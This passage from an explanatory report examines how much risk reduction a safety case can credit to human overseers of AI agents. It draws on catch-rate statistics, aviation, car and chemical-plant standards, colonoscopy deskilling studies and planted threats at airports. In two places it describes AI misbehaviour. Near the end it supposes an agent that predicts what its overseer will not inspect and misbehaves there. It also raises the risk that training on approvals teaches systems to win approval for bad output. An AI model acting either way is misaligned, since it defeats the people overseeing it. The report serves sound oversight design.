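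When overseers do miss some errors, the company should base its credit on the lower end of the range of catch rates that fits the result. If they catch 95 of 100, the best single estimate is 95 per cent, but at 95 per cent confidence the result supports a claim of just under 90 per cent. For the company with six dangerous commands a day, using the lower figure roughly doubles the number of uncaught commands it has to plan for.

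### Many trials on few people

These numbers hold only if each planted error is a separate piece of evidence, and errors shown to the same person are not. Suppose one developer in ten approves every command unread and the other nine catch every dangerous one, so the true catch rate is 90 per cent. If testers pick ten developers at random and show each of them 30 planted errors, there is a 35 per cent chance that all ten are careful. The test would then record 300 catches and no misses, which would seem to support "at least 99 per cent". If the testers instead showed one error each to 300 developers, they would almost certainly find some who don't read the commands.

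Statisticians correct for this by calculating an effective sample size:

*n*<sub>effective</sub> = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*]

Here *n* is the total number of planted errors, *m* is the number shown to each person, and *ρ* measures how alike one person's results are, from 0 (no more alike than results from different people) to 1 (each person catches everything or nothing). With 300 errors, 30 per person and a *ρ* of 0.1, the effective number is 77, and a clean result would support a claim of about 96 per cent. With a *ρ* of 1, the effective number is ten.

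The errors can also be too similar. A test with three hundred variations on one deletion command shows how well developers recognise that command, but provides little evidence of how well they would recognise other ways an agent could destroy data.

The company with 200 developers could solve most of this by planting one or two different errors per person. Anthropic's trial went further, showing each of 1,053 people a single dangerous command. Chance alone would therefore move the 13.6 per cent figure only to somewhere between about 12 and 16 per cent. That range accounts for chance differences among similar testers, but not for the possibility that a company's own developers are more careful or that its agents make subtler mistakes.

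### Why a second reviewer adds less than expected

When one reviewer misses too many errors, the obvious remedy is to add another, as Article 14(5) of the AI Act does for biometric matches. If each reviewer misses 30 per cent of errors and their misses are independent, 9 per cent of errors (0.3 × 0.3) get past both.

Now suppose that one error in five is invisible to both, perhaps because the screen leaves out the information that would reveal it. Each reviewer still misses 30 per cent overall. Those misses consist of the 20 per cent that nobody can see and 12.5 per cent of the remaining errors. Both reviewers then miss:

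0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125² = 0.2125, or about 21 per cent

The second reviewer catches only 29 per cent of the errors the first one missed, although the same person working alone catches 70 per cent of all errors. A third reviewer would hardly help, because no number of reviewers can bring the share of errors missed below 20 per cent. The company has to show both reviewers the same planted errors and count how many get past both, because testing each reviewer separately would not reveal how often they miss the same ones.

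The Claude Code trial allows a comparison of this kind between people and software. The testers refused six of the 116 commands that the automated check missed. They would have refused about 16 if they had caught these as often as they caught dangerous commands in general. A gap this large would rarely arise by chance, so the commands that fooled the software were probably harder for people too. If an overseer sees only what an automated check has passed, their credit should be based on a test that uses commands the check missed.

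Engineers in the process industries, which include chemical plants and fuel depots, have met the same problem with people who check each other's work. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (Process Safety Leadership Group, 2009) sets out how UK sites should analyse the risk of overfilling a petrol tank, which led to the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield depot. The group, made up of regulators and industry, reports that checking often reduces risk less than people expect. Operators may be reluctant to check a colleague's work, or may assume that an experienced colleague got it right. The first person may also take less care because they expect someone to check their work.

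The group asks analysts to explain why the checker would spot an error that the first person did not. Suppose an operator opens the wrong valve and then tells a colleague which valve to check. The colleague will confirm that it is open and miss the error. Two developers who read the same command and the same explanation from the agent are in much the same position. The second developer has a better chance of seeing what the first missed if they instead get a separate tool's list of the files the command would change.

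Analysts using the guidance sort checks into four levels of dependency, ranging from complete to low. Dependency is complete when there is no good reason to expect the checker to find the error, and low when the checker is sufficiently independent and the check is designed to expose the error. The group assigns no probabilities to the levels and leaves those to specialists who can justify them case by case. If there is doubt, or nobody can give a suitable justification, the group tells analysts to claim no risk reduction from the check. Informal checks get little credit because nobody is required to carry them out.

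### Credit in aviation

The FAA gives a pilot response either full credit or none. Once specialists have accepted the crew's response, the analysis assumes that it always succeeds. If the crew cannot carry out the response satisfactorily, the manufacturer has to change the task or the system.

The agency calculates only one of the four chances in the catch-rate formula, the chance that a cue appears. It treats the loss of a warning as a failure condition of its own. If a failure would be catastrophic without its warning, the manufacturer must show that the failure and the loss of its warning will occur together no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers work out the chance of a cue in detail and set the other three chances to 100 per cent.

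This prevents a manufacturer from excusing a poor warning by claiming that most crews would cope. But the analysis treats a response that works 99 times in 100 the same as one that works every time, though the first may lead to crashes.

### Credit in road vehicles

Car manufacturers grant credit in steps under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, which covers hazards caused by faults in electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where it could cause harm, and its controllability, the chance that the driver or others involved can avoid the harm. The three ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level from A to D, where D requires the most rigorous development. Hazards below A need only ordinary quality management.

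The hazard analysis is in Part 3 of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, whose 2018 edition is in force but due for revision. Apart from C0, for events that are controllable in general, there are three controllability classes:

| Class | Share of people able to avoid harm | Level for a possibly fatal hazard in a common situation |
|---|---|---|
| C1, simply controllable | At least 99% | B |
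| C2, normally controllable | 90% to 99% | C |
| C3, difficult to control or uncontrollable | Fewer than 90% | D |

Credit for a driver who can be expected to cope can thus lower the requirement by up to two levels. For a possibly fatal hazard in a rarer situation, this can mean going from B to ordinary quality management.

The evidence for these classes is weaker than the percentages suggest. A European code of practice for driver-assistance systems accepts a C2 rating if 20 ordinary drivers all control the situation in a test. With 95 per cent confidence, that result shows only that at least about 86 per cent of drivers would do so, which is below the 90 per cent that defines the class. Proving C1 would take 299 drivers without a failure. The code describes that as too much effort, and engineers commonly separate C1 from C2 by expert judgement. Manufacturers are therefore least likely to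 have tested for C1, the class that gives the most credit.

*Agonising Over ASILs* (Ellims and Monkhouse, 2018) describes the difficulty of rating a new design with electric motors built into a car's wheels, where the failure of one motor pulls the car to the side. The definition of controllability looked straightforward to the two engineers until they tried to produce statistically meaningful evidence for it. They cite figures showing that only 10 to 20 per cent of people stay calm in a disaster, while about 75 per cent are stunned and think less clearly. They write that the prospects of justifying anything better than C3 on such evidence seem bleak, although drivers probably avoid most potential accidents. Braking is also hard to predict. Published reaction times range from 0.32 seconds to more than four, and some drivers brake too little or release the pedal.

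They found stronger evidence on how drivers respond to a sudden sideways pull. In studies of wind gusts and steering faults, drivers corrected the pull almost at once, without conscious thought. In 89 runs with deliberately triggered motor faults, reaction times were broadly within the half second typical of a reflex. Ellims and Monkhouse conclude that people are likely to respond well to a familiar stimulus to which they have learned an automatic response. They say nobody can be sure what a driver will do after the first half second.

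Hardly any AI oversight is reflexive. A developer judging a command has to read and think, so the fast, consistent responses that can justify a good controllability rating are a poor guide to what developers will do. Familiarity may even make their oversight worse, because the automatic response to an approval prompt is to approve.

In 2018 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, showed how much the rating depends on what the driver is doing when it assessed a generic system that keeps a car centred in its lane. It rated the hazard that the system steers too little and the car leaves the lane at level B if the driver was supervising attentively. It rated the same hazard at level D if the driver was inattentive, because it considered inattention a foreseeable misuse. A manufacturer that claimed B would need evidence that drivers keep watching.

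NHTSA assigned D to the hazard of the system steering too much, even with an attentive driver. So the same driver can earn credit for one failure and none for another, which is a good reason to calculate a separate catch rate for each failure condition.

### Credit in chemical plants and fuel depots

Process engineers limit the credit. They often use layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which takes how often a dangerous event begins and multiplies that frequency by the chance that each independent safeguard fails. If an operator does a task once a week and makes an error one time in 100, the error occurs about once every two years. If another operator then fails to respond to the alarm one time in ten, a tank overflows about once every 19 years.

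That one-in-ten figure is the usual limit. In the UK, the Health and Safety Executive regulates these sites. Its *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* lets a site claim that an operator's response to an alarm reduces risk by a factor of up to 10, or a catch rate of up to 90 per cent. If the site claims more, the alarm and the operator together count as a safety instrumented system and have to meet a much stricter standard, BS EN 61511.

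HSE's guidance on control systems gives one failure in ten as typical for an operator in a well-designed system. One in 100 may be achievable if the site takes exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and keeps monitoring them. The Process Safety Leadership Group requires any claim beyond a factor of 10 to include a formal assessment of how reliably the operator observes the alarm, diagnoses the problem, plans a response and acts. It also supports an industry recommendation that rules out the next integrity level for any function that relies on an operator, which in effect limits the credit to a factor of 100.

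A site gets the factor of 10 only if someone is always there to respond, the response is written down and well practised, and the newest operator has time to complete it. If time pressure or other conditions make the task harder, the analyst may have to assume that the operator fails more often than one time in ten.

The safeguard must also be independent of whatever went wrong. If a tank gauge fails, an alarm from the same gauge gets no credit. Likewise, a company shouldn't count on a coding agent to warn the developer about its own mistake. In a simple analysis, an operator whose error started the event gets no credit for responding to the alarm. This rule could apply to many AI arrangements, because the developer who approves a command often also gave the agent its instructions. If the agent proposes a deletion because the instructions were ambiguous, the developer may read the command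 with the same misunderstanding.

For AI, the most useful part of this approach is the ceiling, because it stops anyone from reaching an impressive figure by multiplying optimistic guesses. But a company that adopted the factor of 10 as its starting assumption would give far too much credit to overseers like Anthropic's testers, who reduced the risk by a factor of 1.2. A plant operator has practised responding to a high-priority alarm that may sound less than once a year, whereas a developer gets hundreds of nearly identical prompts and no alarm. Under ISO 26262, a catch rate of 13.6 per cent would fall into class C3 and earn no credit.

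### The dispute over putting numbers on people

Many safety specialists distrust figures like these. The FAA does not consider it feasible to estimate the probability of crew error, and Cardosi and colleagues, who reviewed pilot response times for the agency, object that there is no standard pilot to whom one figure would apply. A manager who sees a number as precise as "catch rate 94.7 per cent" may overlook this uncertainty and stop asking where the number came from.

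Weaknesses in the usual methods for predicting human error partly support the critics. An analyst picks a general error probability for the type of task and adjusts it for conditions such as time pressure or poor labelling. HSE warns that these methods require expertise and that users can make mistakes in applying them. The Health and Safety Laboratory (2016), HSE's research arm, noted that the process-industry standard refers to human factors but gives little or no guidance on including them in a LOPA.

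Ellims and Monkhouse add that a rating can distract engineers from more important work. Assigning the right integrity level hardly matters if the engineers have set the wrong safety goal. A company could likewise overlook that its agents are leaking passwords while it measures precisely how often developers catch dangerous deletions.

However, when analysts follow FAA guidance that lets them treat the crew's action as accomplished, they are in effect estimating the crew's failure rate at zero, the most optimistic estimate possible. When the FAA assessed the 737 MAX after the first crash, it used a less optimistic figure of 99 correct responses in 100.

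An organisation that finds human performance impossible to quantify can cautiously assume that the person always fails. The Process Safety Leadership Group does this when it refuses credit for a doubtful check. An organisation that makes this assumption can't also claim that the risk is lower because a person is watching.

Some engineers have responded to the uncertainty by collecting better evidence. Stack and Delanoy, in *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies*, report that safety teams often struggle to judge whether they are giving operators the right credit. The two Dow Chemical engineers developed an assessment method so that teams would at least judge it consistently. *LOPA and Human Factors*, a consultancy paper, recommends that a plant support its figures with its own drills, simulations and tests. This partly answers the objection about the standard pilot,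 because a plant that tests its own operators doesn't need a figure for operators in general.

Test results are rarely accurate to a decimal place, as the critics say, but many decisions don't need that accuracy. The company that can tolerate two data losses a year needs a catch rate of 99.9 per cent, so its developers fall short whether they catch 12, 16 or even 90 per cent of dangerous commands. A test result becomes misleading when a decision depends on a difference that the test was too small to detect. If developers caught 95 of 100 planted errors, the company can report that it expects about 110 uncaught commands a year but that there could be as many as 220. If it could accept 110 but not 220, it needs a larger test before it takes credit for their oversight.

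## Keeping the credit valid in use, and when to refuse it

A catch rate measures how well particular people checked a particular system under particular conditions. All of these can change once the system is in use, but the figure in the safety case stays the same until somebody measures it again.

### Why a test result expires

Suppose the company with 200 developers finds that they catch 90 per cent of dangerous commands. Its coding agents propose six such commands a day, so about six get through every ten days. Then the agent's maker releases a better model that proposes only three a day. If the new model has stopped making blatant mistakes but still makes subtle ones, the developers might catch only 70 per cent of the three. About nine would then get through every ten days, so the company would be worse off with the new model.

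People tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, even if the remaining ones are no subtler. Workload can also grow. If each developer now gets 600 commands a day instead of 300, and still has an hour to review them, the time per command falls from 12 seconds to six. A test at the old pace is weak evidence of how well developers review at the new one. Staff also leave, and those who stay may lose practice.

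### Do overseers lose their skill?

Some of the best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel that could become cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced such a system, comparing colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

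This was the only direct evidence of skill loss that the review *Augmentation or erosion?* found. The 19 doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of 795 colonoscopies before the change and 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards. The researchers told The Hospitalist that the drop appeared among most of the doctors, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study did not assign doctors or patients at random, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), notes that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI was introduced, and suggests that the extra workload may have caused the fall. In either case, a detection rate measured before the change would no longer be valid.

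A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. The doctors worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least five millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
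|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After the researchers accounted for which doctor performed each colonoscopy, the less experienced doctors did about as well after using AI as before. But the trial could have missed a moderate decline in performance. Three of these doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. For the experienced group, the results are consistent with anything from a 24 per cent fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12 per cent rise.

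The studies also measured skill at different times. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear some time after people stop using AI, but that would not help an organisation whose overseers use AI every day. Neither study measured how often doctors catch an AI system's errors, but a doctor must be able to find polyps unaided to catch the ones the AI misses.

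Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising AI agents wears down the abilities it requires. They build on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets for the rare moment when it fails. A developer who approves an agent's commands all day seldom writes one, loses track of what the agent has done, and eventually approves commands without much thought.

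Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train AI models on people's approval. If tired overseers approve whatever sounds fluent, training will reward confident plans that are easy to skim, and overseers will scrutinize these even less.

Mitchell and colleagues argue for a position and report no new measurements. Some of their evidence is only distantly related to oversight, such as a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The feedback loop is a hypothesis. They answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine's user evaluates a result, while an agent's user must authorise actions in a plan that is already running. The difference is real, but it doesn't show how fast the user's abilities decline, if they do. The argument justifies retesting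 overseers but gives no basis for predicting the result.

Overseers are advised to take breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly do the underlying work without AI. An organisation could try this with half its overseers and compare how many errors each half catches.

### What developers check and what they skip

Overseers may also check less from the start than the safety case assumes. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025 about what they did before, during and after a coding agent's work. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and 12 used agents daily.

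Developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They listed things it must never delete, agreed a plan with it and split the work into small tasks. They rarely watched it work, and most never chose to look at its reasoning. Afterwards they reviewed the finished code, some much more carefully than others. One developer read and approved every line for serious projects, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

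To get through the review, developers used four shortcuts:

- They checked the agent's plan and assumed that it had followed the plan.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, even though the agent had sometimes written the tests.
- They skimmed the code or the agent's summary of its changes.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they did not know. One developer released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that the lines "looked legit".

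Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations because there is more output than anyone can inspect. That is a fair defence of the developers, but it undermines a safety case based on a person reviewing all code. Testers can also use the shortcuts to choose which errors to plant: a step that departs from the agreed plan, code that passes its tests but does the wrong thing, a small harmful change in a long file, and a mistake in an unfamiliar language.

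Seventeen interviews are too few to show how common each habit is, and the developers may have described their work as more careful than it is. They also gave their agents fairly small tasks, which made live monitoring less necessary. Agents that run for many hours, as in the security tests at Anthropic, are harder to review afterwards.

### Why override rates prove little

The approval screen already records an override rate, the share of outputs that overseers reject or change. A low rate doesn't show whether oversight is working, because it can mean either that the output is good or that nobody is checking.

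When real errors are rare, the override rate hardly depends on whether reviewers catch them. The company's 200 developers receive 60,000 commands a day, of which six are dangerous. If they reject 3 per cent, the figure Anthropic reported for Claude Code users, they reject 1,800 commands. Catching all six dangerous commands rather than none would change the override rate by just 0.01 percentage points.

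Changes over time are more informative. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether people disagree with the agent less often, whether they spend less time on each review while approving as much as before, and whether they still ask for more information when the stakes rise. Such changes are reasons to investigate, and planted errors can help show their cause. If developers override the agent less often but catch as many planted errors as before, the agent has probably improved. If they catch fewer, they are probably checking less.

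Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data to judge performance. The monitoring is also subject to Goodhart's law, under which a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. For example, a developer under pressure to show more rejections can reject some harmless commands.

### Planted threats at airports

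Airport security has planted errors in live work for decades. In threat image projection, an X-ray machine adds a pre-recorded image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports a threat, a message shows whether the machine had projected one. If the screener does not respond to a projected image in time, a message reports the miss (Hofer and Schwaninger, *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*).

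The method measures the share of projected threats that screeners find. It also makes threats less rare and gives screeners feedback, which should help them stay alert.

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that screeners at one European airport found 88 per cent of the projected threats. The researchers asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the images, and estimated from the ratings that 34 per cent of the airport's projected images were unrealistic. In some, the object seemed to pass through another item or lay at an odd angle, and in others a gun lay in plain view on top of a purse. Of the images with loose items in a tray, 65 per cent were unrealistic, compared with only 8 per cent of those with a bag.

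Unrealistic images are probably easier to spot, so the 88 per cent figure is likely to overstate how many real threats screeners would find. Based on the ratings, screeners would still have found about 82 per cent of the realistic images even if they had found every unrealistic one. But an attacker might use a device unlike anything in the image library, and the figure does not measure how often screeners would find such a device.

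Comparisons between screeners are better supported, because screeners who find more projected threats also do better in a certification test. Riz à Porta and colleagues report that, under an EU regulation, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they resume work. The thesis *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, however, describes the reliability and validity of the data as "still poorly researched and not confirmed". Hofer and Schwaninger recommend pooling enough results before judging anyone, and using a large library that represents the items screeners must find.

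If projected threats do keep screeners alert, the measured rate applies only while the airport keeps projecting them. The same limit applies to an AI company that plants errors in live work. It can claim credit for overseers who know that planted errors may appear, but it needs a new measurement if it stops planting them.

### Planting errors in live AI work

A missed image at an airport harms nobody, because the gun is not really in the bag. A planted error in an AI system's output can escape and do real damage. A planted command might run, a colleague might copy a faulty line of code into another project, or a false finding might stay in a patient's file. An organisation can reduce this risk in four ways:

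1. It changes only what the overseer sees, as Anthropic did in its Claude Code trial, and holds back the real output.
2. It blocks the planted output with a control that works whatever the overseer decides.
3. It reveals the error straight after the decision, before anyone else can use the output, and then asks the overseer to review the real output.
4. Every day it matches the errors it planted against those it withdrew, and treats any difference as an incident.

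Some outputs take effect too quickly for this, such as advice to a doctor during an emergency. In these cases, the organisation should test overseers on past cases or in an isolated copy of the system.

The test also needs a library of errors, which can draw on real incidents and near misses. The library has to change with the model, or the test will measure how well people spot the mistakes of earlier versions. The team being tested should not choose the errors. In the UK, the government approves the threat images used to test airport security screeners, according to the Department for Transport's *Threat image projection library software*.

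The company with 200 developers could plant one dangerous command per developer per month, which would give it 200 results a month. Each developer sees about 6,000 commands in that time, so planted commands would be nearly as rare as real ones. If the true catch rate stays at 90 per cent, the measured rate will fall between 86 and 94 per cent in about 19 months out of 20, so a measured rate of 80 per cent would be strong evidence of a decline.

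Each developer would meet only 12 planted commands a year, which is too few to judge individuals. Even if all 200 developers had the same 90 per cent chance of catching each one, about 22 would miss three or more by chance. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed error could prompt a break, a change of task or retraining. A break is a minor inconvenience, but a poor performance review based on three misses would often penalise a developer for bad luck.

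### Who collects the data, and when to test again

The deployer has to collect the results, because it employs the overseers and controls their workload. The team that wants to use the AI system has an interest in a high catch rate, so a separate safety or audit group should choose the errors and count the misses. Whoever approves the safety case needs the pooled results, including false alarms. The provider should see which errors got through, since other customers may face the same ones. Regulators or outside auditors should be able to inspect the records. Overseers should see their own results, but their managers need only the team's results.

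Somebody also has to check that the data arrive. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) required airports to report their threat image results, but the reports were incomplete in every fiscal year from 2009 to 2014. According to a US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit quoted by HSToday, the causes were incompatible software and a lack of automatic uploading. GAO (2016) recommended that airports submit complete results, by hand if necessary, and that the TSA analyse them nationally. A company that pools results from several offices should likewise report how many are missing, because an office too busy to send its data may also be too busy to check outputs properly.

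Several changes should trigger a new test:

| Change | Reason to test again |
|---|---|
| New model, tools or permissions | The system may make different errors |
| Training on overseers' approvals | The system may get better at winning approval for bad output |
| New screen or style of explanation | The cue may be harder to notice |
| More outputs per overseer | Each check gets less time |
| Different overseers, or less experienced ones | The old result describes other people |
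| A fall in the planted-error catch rate | Overseers may have stopped checking |
| A serious real error that nobody caught | The test may have left out that kind of error |
| A year without any of these | Overseers may have lost practice |

Until it has the new result, the company should keep using the old version or assess the risk as if nobody were checking. Providers may update a model every few weeks, and a full test each time would be expensive. For a minor update, the company could give the new version to 50 developers first, plant extra errors in their work and compare their catch rate with their colleagues' rate.

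### When to refuse credit

Retesting will not help if the overseer was never able to do the job. An organisation should refuse credit when an expert with unlimited time cannot recognise the error from the information the overseer will have. It should also refuse credit when a proper check takes longer than the overseer has during the busiest period, unless a test under that pressure shows a good enough catch rate.

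Irreversible harm is a less obvious reason to refuse credit. Pilots and surgeons prevent it all the time, so it can't rule out credit altogether. Credit should be refused when the harm is also severe and the overseer is the only barrier. An overseer who catches 90 per cent of errors still misses one in ten, and nobody can repair the result. The FAA's rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe makes sense here too, because a missed check is far more common than most equipment failures. A tested overseer can still receive limited credit alongside other safeguards.

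The last ground for refusing credit is that nobody can build a realistic test. The hardest case is an AI system that deliberately hides its actions. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent could predict what its overseer is unlikely to inspect and misbehave where it expects no inspection. Testers can plant errors in places they think overseers neglect, but the agent may know those places better than the testers do. Catching the planted errors would then be weak evidence that overseers would catch the agent's own misbehaviour. The developer would have no basis for estimating how likely its staff are to notice it, even if it believes they would.

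### What to use instead

Often the simplest replacement is to narrow permissions, such as by denying the coding agent access to files outside its project. Boeing took the same approach when it limited how far the redesigned MCAS could push the nose down. But an agent with fewer permissions can do less useful work.

The company could also make actions reversible, for example by keeping deleted files for 30 days. If the agent deletes a database, work is interrupted but the data can be recovered, provided that someone notices within 30 days, the backup works and the agent can't delete the backup too. This does not help with a leaked password, because the disclosure can't be undone.

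A delay works in a similar way. If large deletions take effect only after 24 hours, the database's owner has time to object. But the delay only postpones the loss unless the owner receives a notice and reads it, so the company would have to test whether that happens too.

Automated checks can examine every command without getting tired. Mitchell and colleagues recommend them for properties that require no judgement, such as whether a command would change files outside the project. The check should be independent of the agent, because if both rely on the same wrong configuration file, the check may approve the agent's mistake. Even a good check needs other safeguards, since the one in Anthropic's trial missed about one dangerous command in nine.

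If the remaining risk is too high after all this, the company should not deploy the agent for that task. It may still be able to use the agent on copies of its data, where a deletion does no harm.

### Reasons to keep a person anyway

An overseer is still needed when credit is refused, because somebody has to answer for the decision to use the system. That person needs the authority to restrict or withdraw it. A developer with 12 seconds to review each command is a poor choice, because making that developer accountable would create what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

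People are also needed to hear appeals. An applicant whose loan the software refused may be able to point out that the debt on file belongs to someone else with the same name, a cue that the first reviewer never had. For some automated decisions, the GDPR gives people the right to ask for human intervention and to contest the result. Appeals correct only the errors that someone notices and contests, usually after some harm has occurred, so they are a weak basis for claiming that the system will seldom do harm.

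An organisation also needs people who understand the work well enough to learn from failures. The developer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study who read every line explained that colleagues make decisions that rely on the developer knowing exactly how the code works, a reason unrelated to catching errors. The same knowledge helps in finding the cause when something breaks. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an organisation can end up with nobody who understands the work well enough to oversee it. Regular work without AI could help prevent this, even if it never raises the catch rate.

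Green's objection applies here too, since a visible overseer can make a faulty system look safer than it is. If a person stays for accountability, appeals or learning, the safety case should describe that role and state that it claims no risk reduction from their checking.
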